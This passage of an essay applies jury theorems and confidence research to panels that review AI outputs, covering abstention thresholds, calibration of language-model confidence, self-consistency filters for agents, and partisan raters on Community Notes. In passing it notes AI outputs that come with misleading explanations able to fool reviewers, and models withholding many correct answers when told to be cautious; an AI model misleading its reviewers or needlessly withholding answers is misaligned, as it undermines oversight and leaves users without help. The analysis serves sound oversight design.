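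Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Like the bidder, the voter has to consider the circumstances in which their choice would change the result. A vote is decisive only when the others are tied or nearly tied, and an uninformed vote is then more likely to overturn an informed majority than to protect one.

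A reviewer who can't tell whether a piece of code is safe could reason the same way. The reviewer needs to know only that some colleague probably has the answer and that this colleague shares the reviewer's goal, not which colleague it is.

### Offsetting a known bias

The advice changes when some voters ignore the evidence. Battaglini and colleagues, again following Feddersen and Pesendorfer, add two "partisans" who always vote for A. Suppose all the uninformed independents still abstain. If A is right, it gets the two partisan votes plus those of any informed voters, so it leads by at least two, and a single vote for B can't change the result. If B is right, the partisans may be keeping it from winning, and a vote for B may change that. A vote for B can therefore help but can't hurt, so it is no longer best for all the uninformed independents to abstain.

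It would also be a mistake for every uninformed voter to choose B, because together they would often defeat A when A was right. With two partisans, each uninformed voter should instead vote for B with probability 0.36 and otherwise abstain. With four partisans, the probability rises to 0.76. No uninformed voter should vote for A, even when A is somewhat more likely to be right. If A's chance of being right is five in nine, the probabilities of voting for B fall only to 0.33 and 0.73, so uninformed voters should often vote for the option they consider less likely to be right.

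If two AI judges on a panel approve everything, an unsure reviewer can cancel one of those approvals by voting "unsafe", while abstaining leaves both standing. But voting to offset a bias works only if reviewers know its direction and size. A reviewer who guesses the direction wrongly adds to the bias. A developer who knows that a judge approves everything would do better to remove it from the panel.

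### Degrees of expertise

Most reviewers know something without being certain. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) extends the theory to voters in this position. Each voter in the model leans towards one option and knows the probability $q$ that the lean is right, which can be anything from 0.5 (a pure guess) to 1. As before, the voters share a goal and voting takes no time or effort.

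McMurray proves that in equilibrium, when each voter responds as well as possible to the others, people vote if their $q$ is above some threshold $T$ and abstain if it is below. Someone who is 60% sure may abstain because the other voters are right more often than wrong, so the better option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. A mistaken vote can erase a one-vote lead, while a correct vote can only make up a one-vote deficit, which is rarer. A mistaken vote is therefore more likely to be decisive, and a voter needs more than slight confidence to make up for that.

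In a large electorate the threshold solves

$$\mathbb{E}(q \mid q \ge T) = \frac{T^2}{T^2 + (1-T)^2},$$

where the left side is the average accuracy of the people who vote. If accuracy is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the solution is $T = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and 59% of people vote. The average accuracy of the whole electorate is 0.75, so some people of below-average accuracy should vote, even in an electorate with any number of near-experts. In another of McMurray's examples, the best-informed person is right only 51% of the time. The threshold is then about 0.503, and 56% vote.

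The earlier results are special cases. If everyone is equally accurate, everyone should vote, as in Condorcet's theorem. If people either know the answer or know nothing, only those who know should vote, as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model without partisans.

McMurray also proves that the best possible pattern of abstention for the group is itself an equilibrium, so no voter has a reason to depart from it. Pressing more people to vote would make the decision less accurate, and so would discouraging moderately informed people from voting. Abstention helps because majority rule counts every vote equally, while an ideal rule would give more weight to more accurate voters. People who are unsure partly correct for this when they abstain, since they give their own votes a weight of zero, but compulsory voting removes this information about who is unsure.

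This implies that no single confidence threshold is right for every review panel. A reviewer who is 60% sure should abstain if their colleagues are strong but vote if they are weak. Adding a strong reviewer raises the threshold for everyone else.

All of this assumes that people know their own accuracy. McMurray considers voters who notice overconfidence in others but not in themselves. They still vote only when their confidence passes a threshold, but more of them vote. Turnout was already optimal, so the extra votes should make the group less accurate. This is the mild case, because the people who feel surest are still the most accurate and the covariance between voting and accuracy stays positive.

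### Learning when to abstain

McMurray's model assumes voters know how accurate they are, while Karge models how reviewers might find out. Reviewer $i$ has a fixed accuracy $p_i$ on one type of task with two possible answers, but doesn't know the value of $p_i$. In each of $T-1$ practice rounds, the reviewer answers a new task in private and then learns whether the answer was right. In round $T$ the reviewer either votes or abstains, and only the votes in this round count. Practice gives reviewers evidence about their accuracy but doesn't improve it.

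A Beta distribution represents what the reviewer believes about $p_i$. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, work like running counts of right and wrong answers. Beta(1,1) is flat, which means that the reviewer considers every level of accuracy equally plausible. A right answer adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a wrong answer adds 1 to $\beta$, so the curve grows narrower as the record gets longer. The reviewer's confidence is the probability, according to this curve, of being better than a coin toss:

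$$C_i = P(\Psi_i > 0.5), \qquad \Psi_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i, \beta_i).$$

The reviewer votes if $C_i$ is greater than a threshold $\tau$, which Karge calls a gate, and otherwise abstains.

A reviewer who starts at Beta(1,1) and gets three answers right and two wrong now has the belief Beta(4,3). The area under this curve to the right of 0.5 is 42/64, or about 0.66, so the reviewer votes if the gate is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.75.

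In this model, confidence is how sure a reviewer is of being generally competent at the task, not the probability that a particular verdict is right. The reviewer with the Beta(4,3) belief is about 65% sure of beating a coin but expects to be right only 57% of the time. The gate depends only on past rounds, so it can't pick out the cases on which a reviewer is most accurate. A reviewer of accuracy $p_i$ who passes the gate is still right with probability $p_i$, so any gain comes from changing which reviewers vote.

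The chance that a reviewer passes the gate follows from the binomial distribution:

$$q_i = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\{C_i(k) > \tau\} \binom{T-1}{k} p_i^k (1-p_i)^{T-1-k}.$$

Here $C_i(k)$ is the reviewer's confidence after $k$ right answers in practice, and the term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ keeps only the records good enough to pass. The expected lead of right votes over wrong ones is then $M = \sum_i (2p_i - 1)\,q_i$. When $M$ is positive, Karge proves that the majority is right with probability at least

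$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{M^2}{2\sum_i \left[(T-1)(2p_i-1)^2 + 4\right]}\right).$$

The proof reveals the reviewers' answers one at a time and bounds how much each one can change the expected final lead. It then applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on how far a total built up this way can stray from its expected value.

The convergence theorem extends Condorcet's result to panels that use a gate. As the number of reviewers grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 under two conditions. First, the average accuracy of all reviewers, including those who abstain, must exceed one half by a fixed margin. Second, every reviewer with an accuracy of 0.5 or more must have at least some fixed, positive probability of voting, so the gate cannot keep getting stricter without limit for new members.

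### Simulated panels with a gate

Karge ran 2,000 simulations of the whole process for each setting, with 20 rounds in each simulation. Half the reviewers had an accuracy of 0.35 and half 0.75, for an average of 0.55. Panels with a gate of 0.5 were right more often than panels in which everyone voted, and more often than panels in which every reviewer had an accuracy of 0.55.

The formula for $q_i$ shows why. With a flat starting belief and a gate of 0.5, a reviewer votes after getting at least 10 of the 19 practice tasks right. The stronger reviewers do this 99% of the time and the weaker ones 9% of the time. Letting the rest abstain raises the expected share of correct votes from 55% to 72%. For a panel of 50, the chance of a correct majority rises from roughly 73% to 99%. The proven bound guarantees only a 17% chance for the same panel, and guaranteeing 95% would take nearly 800 reviewers.

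The gate also helped when Karge had the competent reviewers start out underestimating their own ability and the incompetent ones overestimating theirs, because feedback corrected these beliefs. For example, if the false belief carries as much weight as four earlier answers, the competent reviewers still vote 97% of the time after 19 practice rounds, and the incompetent ones vote 19% of the time.

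Very strict gates made the panels worse. At a gate of 0.999, a reviewer needs 17 right answers out of 19, which even the stronger reviewers achieve only 11% of the time. Only about three of the 50 would then vote. Nearly all the votes would come from strong reviewers, but there would be too few for their errors to cancel out.

These results depend on feedback. Without practice rounds, reviewers with inverted beliefs would act on them, and only the weaker half would vote. Practice rounds don't help much if the beliefs are strong enough. If the false belief weighs as much as 28 earlier answers, the weaker reviewers vote 70% of the time after all 19 rounds and the stronger ones 11%. Only 40% of the votes are right, and a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. The theorem's two conditions, as Karge states them, don't rule this case out, because the average accuracy is still 0.55 and every competent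 reviewer has some chance of voting. The guarantee also requires reviewers' starting beliefs and gates to be similar, or at least not to favour the less competent.

Feedback of this quality is hard to get in AI review. Someone has to establish the right answer for every practice task, even for reviewers who would have abstained. The final task must also be of the same kind as the practice tasks, because a reviewer with an excellent record on ordinary outputs might still be easy to fool with an output that comes with a misleading explanation.

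The other essential assumption is that reviewers make errors independently. If the 25 stronger reviewers in the panel of 50 were copies of one AI model and always made the same mistakes, their votes would carry no more information than a single vote, and the panel would be right about 75% of the time instead of 99%. Karge leaves correlated errors and tests on real language models to future work.

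### Laboratory tests with informed and uninformed voters

Economists have tested whether people abstain when the theory implies they should. Battaglini and colleagues recruited 56 Princeton students and put them in groups of seven, reshuffled after each of 30 rounds. In each round a die picked one of two jars. Both held six white balls, plus two red ones in jar A or two yellow ones in jar B. Each student privately saw the colour of one ball. A coloured ball revealed the jar and a white one gave no information, so on average a quarter of the students knew which jar it was. They could vote for either jar or abstain. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds a computer added two or four votes for jar A, and the students knew this.

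All 422 choices by informed students were votes for the right jar. The table shows what the uninformed students did.

| Chance that the jar is A | Computer votes for A | Theory: should vote B | Voted B | Voted A | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 76% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 6% | 63% |
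| 5/9 | 4 | 73% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

The students abstained when there was no bias to offset, and they voted against the computer more often as it cast more votes. A simpler theory, that people vote when they feel sure and abstain when they don't, predicts no votes for B in any row. It does explain one result, that 20% voted for A when A was slightly more likely and the computer cast no votes.

Even a few votes from uninformed students made the group less accurate. When exactly one student was informed and the computer cast no votes, the group would always have been right if the others had abstained. Instead, it was right 87.5% of the time when the jars were equally likely and 75% of the time when jar A was favoured.

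The experiment is good evidence that people can follow the logic of the swing voter's curse, but its conditions made this unusually easy. A student who saw a white ball knew it carried no information, so nobody could be confidently wrong. The students also knew exactly how many biased votes there were and which way they went.

### When people defer too much

Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide?*, tested a case where nobody is certain. They put 141 participants in Copenhagen into fixed groups of three that guessed which of two boxes held a prize. Each participant received a hint and knew how reliable all three hints were. The table's "right" columns give the chance that the group chooses the correct box. The "deferred" column gives the share of choices in which participants with the less reliable hints abstained, except in the last row, where all hints were equally reliable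 and the share covers all participants.

| Reliability of the three hints | Deferred | Right if all vote | Right if one best-informed person decides | Right in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | 92% | 83% | 90% | 87% |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 42% | 90% | 83% | 84% |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.79 | 32% | 91% | 83% | 86% |
| 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 6% | 89% | 79% | 83% |

In the first row, nearly everyone with a weak hint abstained, which was the right choice. In the second row, the expert was barely better than the others and all three should have voted, but participants with the less reliable hints abstained 42% of the time. People with equally reliable hints (0.79) abstained only 6% of the time when their partners were no better informed. Having a slightly better expert in the group made people withhold useful votes.

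Coordination explains part of this. In the first two rows, both "everyone votes" and "only the expert votes" are equilibria. If one less informed participant votes and disagrees with the expert, the other can break the tie, which is better than leaving it to a coin toss. If one abstains, the other should too. A group can therefore get stuck in the worse pattern. But coordination can't explain the third row. When the two better-informed participants both vote, the least informed participant's vote matters only if those two disagree, and a 79% reliable vote is then clearly better than a coin toss. Almost a third abstained anyway. Morton and Tyran conclude that people follow a norm of "letting the experts decide", even where it makes the group less accurate.

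Human reviewers who work beside an AI judge with a slightly better record may also abstain. Their abstentions would seem modest and sensible, but the panel would lose votes it needed.

### Voting against one's own evidence

Most outputs that reviewers check are probably harmless, so a reviewer often has a strong expectation before looking at a case. Mengel and Rivas (2017), in *Common value elections with private information and informative priors*, studied voters in this position. They placed 188 participants at the University of Essex in groups of four to choose between red and blue. In some sessions the two colours were equally likely to be right, and in others blue was right 95% of the time. Each participant received a private signal and knew its accuracy, which ranged from 0.5 to 1 in some sessions and from 0.5 to 0.75 in others. The groups changed after each of 30 rounds.

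In the sessions with the wider range of accuracy, people should abstain when their signal is less than 67% accurate, or about 34% of the time, but they abstained about 28% of the time. With equal odds, nobody has a reason to vote against their own signal, but around 10% of votes did go against the voter's signal, rising to around 25% among votes with the weaker signals.

When blue is the strong favourite, a voter with a red signal may reasonably still believe that blue is right, but that belief alone is not a reason to vote blue. If the red signal is 70% accurate, for example, blue still has an 89% chance of being right. Everyone with a blue signal is already voting blue, so in the equilibrium for the wider range, a voter with a red signal should vote blue only if the signal is less than 54% accurate, abstain if it is between 54% and 86% accurate, and vote red if it is more than 86% accurate.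 Abstaining lets the others' better evidence decide, whereas another vote for blue would hide this voter's evidence against it.

Participants didn't abstain nearly enough. In the rounds where blue was right, 56% of those with a red signal voted blue and only 25% abstained. Mengel and Rivas also found that when blue was the favourite, more accurate signals could make groups less accurate, because participants took too little account of signal quality. In a safety review, a reviewer who saw a faint sign of danger would similarly vote "safe" because most outputs are. A colleague with much stronger evidence of danger could then lose the vote.

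In the experiments, people abstained too much when an expert was in the group and too little when one answer was the obvious favourite. These results don't point to a general tendency in either direction, so a designer who knows only that abstention is allowed can't tell which error to expect.

### When voting is costly

So far, voting has taken no effort, and people have abstained because of what they knew. Reviewers may also abstain because giving a verdict takes effort. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, study an electorate in which most people favour the better option, A. Each person votes only if they estimate that the chance of their vote being decisive is at least as high as a personal threshold, which represents the effort of voting. Those who vote always choose the option they favour.

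If people correctly estimate the chance that their vote will decide the election, turnout collapses as the electorate grows, because a single vote almost never decides a large election. Eventually, only people for whom voting is no burden at all still vote. The side with more of these people wins, even if it is the minority.

Real turnout is much higher than that, so Meir and Ghalme also consider people who feel that their vote matters whenever the race looks close, however many others are voting. A clear lead then discourages people on both sides who find voting more burdensome, while a narrow lead encourages them. Turnout can settle only when nearly equal numbers on each side are willing to vote, or when the only voters are those for whom voting is no burden. In the first case, the election is almost tied, even though A has more supporters in the population.

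Whether A still wins depends on how quickly its expected lead, as a share of the votes, shrinks as the electorate grows. Chance variation in this share shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the electorate. If the lead shrinks more slowly than this, A's chance of winning approaches 1, as in Condorcet's theorem. If it shrinks faster, A's chance approaches one half. If the two shrink at the same rate, A's chance approaches a value between one half and 1. In one example, where 60% of people support A, its chance of winning in the stable, nearly tied equilibrium approaches about 0.952, so the worse option wins about one election in twenty even in very large electorates.

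Abstaining to save effort lacks the benefit that McMurray found, because those who abstain may be as accurate as those who vote. It can also favour one side if one verdict takes more work than the other. Suppose that 100 reviewers are all sure of their views, and 60 think an output is unsafe while 40 think it is safe. An "unsafe" verdict requires a written report, and only 20 of the 60 submit one, while 30 of the 40 give a "safe" verdict, which takes a single click. The output passes by 30 votes to 20.

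## Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Jury theory's case for abstention assumes that people know roughly how likely they are to be right. They often do, even when it is hard to see how. In the 1970s, the psychologist Asher Koriat asked people to match word pairs from languages they had never heard, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". People were right on 53.6% of the matches they called wild guesses and 65.9% of those they thought reasonably likely to be right.

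In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat (2012) reports that most people had guessed right on most of the word pairs in a task, so the right answer was usually also the popular one. He then repeated the task with many pairs on which most people guess wrong, and on those pairs people were more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence rose with the number of others who gave the same answer, although nobody knew what the others had said.

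### The self-consistency model

According to Koriat's model, a person facing a question with two possible answers calls a few considerations to mind, which may be facts, associations or hunches. The person picks the answer that most of them support, and feels more confident the more the considerations agree. A statistician reasons similarly that if nearly all of a sample points one way, another sample probably will too. Confidence is therefore an estimate of how likely the person is to give the same answer again, although people interpret it as the chance that they are right.

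People with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations. If most of the pool favours one answer, most people choose it, and the considerations each of them thinks of tend to agree. The few who choose the other answer have usually thought of considerations on both sides, so they feel less sure.

Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool suggest that an output is safe, and that each reviewer thinks of five. Then 84% of reviewers will answer "safe". If reviewers instead abstain unless at least four of their five considerations agree, only 56% vote, and 94% of those votes are for "safe". Abstention therefore raises the accuracy of the votes from 84% to 94% if the output is safe, but lowers it from 16% to about 6% if the output is unsafe. In a large panel, "safe" wins with or without abstention, but abstention removes most of the dissent that might have prompted someone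 to look again.

Response time has the same problem as reported confidence. Koriat found that people answer faster when the considerations they think of favor the same answer, so on questions that most people get wrong, wrong answers come faster than right ones.

### Taking the more confident answer

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested what happens when a group relies on its most confident member. Participants answered two-option questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. Koriat then put the ratings on a common scale, so that people who always gave high numbers had no advantage, and matched participants into "virtual pairs". For each question he took the more confident member's answer, and he compared the resulting score with that of the pair's more accurate member.

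Taking the more confident of two people's answers worked well when the questions were typical of their kind. In a visual task in which people spotted which of two displays contained an odd item, the more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the more accurate member of the pair. Taking the most confident of three people's answers raised the figure to 71.9%.

Koriat then showed people pairs of irregular lines and shapes, deliberately including many that mislead most people, and asked which line was longer or which shape was larger. Across 39 virtual pairs of participants, the more confident answers were right 85.9% of the time on items that most people get right, compared with 82.5% for the better member of each pair. On items that most people get wrong, the more confident answers were right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 31.9%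 for the less confident answers. General-knowledge questions gave the same pattern. The more confident of two people who disagree is probably right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but probably wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The loss on misleading items was about twice the gain on ordinary ones, so taking the more confident answer beats relying on the better member only if most people get at least two-thirds of the items right. Most people do get most everyday questions right, and Koriat concludes that someone who can't tell misleading items from ordinary ones will generally benefit from following confidence. Reviewers of AI outputs may face a less favourable mix, because the outputs that most need catching often look fine to nearly everyone.

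Confidence filtering makes the covariance between voting and accuracy positive on cases where the reviewers' shared belief is true and negative on cases where it is false. The panel cannot distinguish the two kinds of case using its own votes and confidence ratings, because the vote split and the ratings can be identical in both.

### When the partners can talk

Real reviewers might catch such mistakes by talking them over. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with students who answered alone, discussed each question with a partner and then agreed on a joint answer. One experiment used pairs of lines, and the other used statements about geography, such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which most people wrongly believe.

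Discussion widened the split. Accuracy rose from 79% alone to 89% jointly on the geography statements that most people judge correctly, but fell from 34% to 21% on the misleading ones, which most people get wrong. Confidence rose on both. When the students later answered alone again, their accuracy on the misleading statements was 26%, so part of the drop persisted. Across all the statements, joint answers were not significantly more accurate than individual ones, so an evaluator looking only at the overall average would have missed both effects.

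Confidence explains only part of this. When partners disagreed, the more confident one prevailed in 58% of cases in the line experiment and 65% in the geography experiment. The joint answers moved further in both directions than confidence alone would predict. The partners' arguments probably explain the rest, since considerations drawn from a misleading pool can persuasively support the wrong answer.

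The results may not apply to questions where someone can prove the answer. Koriat cites work by Trouche and colleagues (2014) in which people with the right solution to a reasoning problem convinced their group even when they were less confident than those who were wrong. A reviewer who can run a piece of code and show that it deletes the wrong file has this kind of proof, but one who only finds the code suspicious does not.

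Warning people that some questions are deceptive doesn't seem to help them pick those questions out either, according to research that was still under way when Koriat reported it. Average confidence is also little help. Koriat compared four geography statements that people commonly got right with four that they commonly got wrong, and people agreed about equally often on both sets. Average confidence was 84% on the first set and 81% on the second.

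### Overconfidence as a personal trait

A reviewer can be confident about a wrong answer without being overconfident in general. In Koriat's model, the same reviewer can be confident and right about one case, then equally confident but wrong about the next. Consistent overconfidence would be a different and easier problem, because a developer could hold an overconfident reviewer to a stricter threshold. That correction would work only if the reviewer's overconfidence were stable across tasks.

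Researchers distinguish three forms of overconfidence:

- **Overestimation** is thinking you scored better than you did.
- **Overplacement** is thinking you did better than others when you didn't.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested whether overestimation, overplacement and overprecision are stable across tasks, over time and between different ways of measuring them, and found mixed evidence. In a poster on the same project, Li, Hale and Moore (2024) describe tests in which participants predicted baseball results, solved visual puzzles and guessed people's weights, with a follow-up ten months later. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable across the tasks, but overprecision may have been, depending on how they measured it. The follow-up added a test from Binnendyk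 and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, in which participants identify objects in fuzzy images. It is designed to measure general overconfidence. Scores on it correlated with the other tasks about as strongly as those tasks correlated with each other.

*Individual differences overconfidence a common core*, a summary published by the business school INSEAD, reports the opposite conclusion. It describes research in which the three forms share a "core overconfidence" that is stable over short and long periods. But it also reports that single measures usually correlate only modestly with one another. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a weak trait can show up clearly when researchers combine many measures, even if any one measure does little to predict how a person will do on another task. A developer usually has a reviewer's record on only one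 or two kinds of output, which is a poor basis for predicting that reviewer's overconfidence on a third.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy) reports that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. A rule such as "vote if you are 80% sure" would therefore let through too many weak verdicts on hard cases and discard too many good ones on easy cases. People make the opposite error when they compare themselves with others, believing they are worse than others on difficult tasks and better on easy ones. On hard cases, a reviewer who follows jury theory and asks whether colleagues know more may therefore abstain too often, while one who asks only "am I probably right?" may vote too often.

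### What an AI model's stated confidence measures

A developer can get a confidence figure from an AI model by asking for it in words or by reading the probability the model gave its chosen answer. Both carry some information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by Kumaran and colleagues, found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy in four models was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for calibrated answer probabilities. Adjusting the stated figures using questions with known answers cut their gap to between 0.005 and 0.032, so a model's stated confidence can be far too high and still be usable after correction.

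Like other forms of rescaling, however, this correction rarely changes which answers a model gives at a given coverage, and it may fail on new material. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes earlier work in which raw model confidence became unreliable when the questions came from a different domain, and it recommends testing confidence empirically before treating it as a probability. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that the quality of stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it.

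The important question for abstention is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) examined this with a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, which did not mention abstaining, a model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated how likely its answer was to be correct. In the second, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, which would send the answer to a user, or to abstain, which would show the user "I don't know".

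The table shows results for four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, on factual questions with four options and science questions with ten. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Model and questions | Accuracy on all answers | Abstained when right | Abstained when wrong | Accuracy on answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, factual | 54% | 62% | 75% | 64% |
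| Gemma 4, factual | 58% | 14% | 17% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, factual | 64% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Qwen 3, factual | 65% | 7% | 13% | 66% |
| Gemma 3, science | 29% | 78% | 85% | 38% |
| Gemma 4, science | 49% | 2% | 10% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, science | 32% | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Qwen 3, science | 43% | 18% | 41% | 51% |

Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so abstention always improved accuracy. The gains were small, though, unless the model abstained a great deal. GPT-4o gained the most on the factual questions, but it also withheld nearly two-thirds of its right answers. The instructions warned the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on these questions fell from 72% to 35%.

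Kumaran compared the two kinds of confidence by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%. Stated confidence on a labelled scale scored between 53% and 65%, and answer probabilities scored between 62% and 80%. Kumaran also used this measure to test how well confidence separates the answers a model later keeps from those it withholds. Stated confidence typically scored 13 points higher on this test than on separating right answers from wrong ones, while answer probabilities usually scored about the same on both.

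Confidence may predict abstention better than it predicts correctness simply because the model abstains whenever its confidence is low, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a typical score of 64%, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 49%. This argument assumes that answer probabilities are a good stand-in for the model's evidence, which is plausible for these models but not certain.

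Measurements inside the models support this. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before it saw any request to commit or abstain. The classifiers scored 94% at predicting whether the model would later commit or abstain, but only 66% at predicting whether its answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

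When an AI judge withholds the same verdicts it rated as doubtful, that is weak evidence that either its confidence ratings or its abstentions are sound, because both may come from the same readiness to commit to an answer.

Kumaran found the same pattern in 15 of 16 tests of four reasoning models. For these models, though, answer probabilities aren't clearly a better guide to correctness than stated confidence, which did better in four of the seven tests where Kumaran could compare the two. By the end of a long chain of reasoning, a model has often settled on an answer, and the probability of that answer reflects little of the uncertainty earlier in the chain.

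### Repeated runs of the same model

One can also run a model several times and treat agreement between its answers as confidence. This is close to how Koriat thinks people judge their own answers, and it has a similar weakness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents built on four models, all since superseded, with 200 questions that required searching for documents and combining facts from them. Each agent attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. Mehta compared a single run with a majority vote over three runs, and with a filter that accepts an answer only if all three runs agree.

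| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting hardly helped, because an early mistake, such as a poor search, tends to lead to the same wrong answer each time. Abstaining on disagreement helped three of the four models considerably, but it also removed many right answers. Per 100 questions, it removed about 11 of Claude's 18.5 wrong answers and about 27 of its 81.5 right ones.

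Agreement between runs also predicted failure better than the model's stated confidence did. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, Mehta used the same kind of score as Kumaran, where chance is 50%. Agreement scored 65% for Claude, 73% for GPT-5 and 74% for Llama, while stated confidence scored 52%, 55% and 48%. Combining the two was no better than using agreement alone.

Tasks on which an agent is consistently wrong limit what this filter can achieve. Mehta counts a task as consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Between 5.5% and 10% of tasks were consistently wrong, depending on the model. Agreement between runs couldn't reveal these errors, which made up 61% of all errors for Claude but only 25% for Llama, whose behaviour was less steady. Requiring more runs to agree has limited effect on them. For GPT-5, requiring five agreeing runs instead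 of three raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.2% and cut coverage to 48%.

The problem was worst on hard questions. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a question that the models mostly got wrong, and in 52 of those its answer was marked wrong. Some of the 52 answers were actually correct, such as "Pasek and Paul", which was rejected because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". Mehta estimates that about 30% were wrongly rejected in this way. In the remaining 36 or so cases, consistency accompanied a wrong answer, much as confidence did on Koriat's misleading questions.

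Agreement between runs also depends on how much the runs can vary. Gemini at first repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs, because the service didn't fully apply the setting that controls randomness. In those runs, nearly every answer would have passed the filter, whether right or wrong. When Koriat had participants answer the line and shape questions again a week later, they also tended to repeat themselves. The correlation between a person's two sets of answers was 0.63, compared with 0.02 between the members of a virtual pair. On the items that most people get right, a person's more confident answers were only about 3 points more accurate than their less confident ones, compared with 7 points when the answers came from two different people. A second opinion from the same source adds less than one from a different source, which is one reason to use panels of different AI judges,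 provided that their errors differ.

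## Reviewers who have a stake or have been persuaded

Reviewers can also feel sure for reasons that have little to do with the case. People who want a particular result, or who arrive with a firm opinion, rarely feel unsure, so they rarely abstain. Others feel sure because they were convinced by an argument that came with the output. Both groups vote because they are confident, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

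### Volunteers who choose what to judge

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social media platform X, provides a detailed public record of what people choose to judge. It began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate those notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Nobody assigns the work, so each volunteer in effect abstains on almost everything. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, report that most ratings came from people who came across a note while using Twitter as usual, which made them more likely to rate notes on posts by accounts they followed. Since late 2025, AI accounts have written some of the notes, so volunteers now also review AI output.

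MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) summarises a study of the early volunteers by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's post as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's post as a Republican's. Democrats also rated 83.1% of fellow Democrats' notes helpful, but only 43.3% of Republicans' notes. Republicans rated 87.1% of fellow Republicans' notes helpful, but only 25.9% of Democrats' notes.

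Rand points out that such a system could still work, because each side would police the other's false posts. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the flagged posts, and for 86% of these, at least one fact-checker agreed that the post was misleading. That is encouraging, though the sample is small, "at least one" is a lenient test, and the sample includes only posts that somebody flagged. If an author's allies skip a false post, it will be caught only if opponents flag it, and they may not have seen it.

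The Community Notes volunteers who rate the most also have the strongest political leanings. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings and found that a fifth of the raters had cast roughly four-fifths of them. They estimated each rater's political leaning from ratings of notes on posts by known Democrats and Republicans, then sorted the raters into ten groups by activity. On a scale where anything above 2 indicates two distinct camps, the separation was 2.8 among the least active tenth and 4.2 among the most active.

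In terms of the covariance identity, voting rates rise with partisanship, but we don't know how they vary with accuracy. Nobody has established which of the 184 million ratings were right, and a strong partisan can still be right about a particular note.

Even so, a few very active people can change the results. Nudo and colleagues reran X's published code without the ten most active raters, out of about 1.3 million. Of 152,565 notes that had been visible to the public, 4,587 lost that status, and 7,768 notes that had been rated not helpful lost that rating. Some of these changes may be due to removing so many ratings, regardless of the raters' politics.

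### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

Twitter at first displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. One side could meet that condition by turning up in greater numbers. In February 2022 the company switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that people with different rating histories both find helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed it at Twitter, predict the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

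$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

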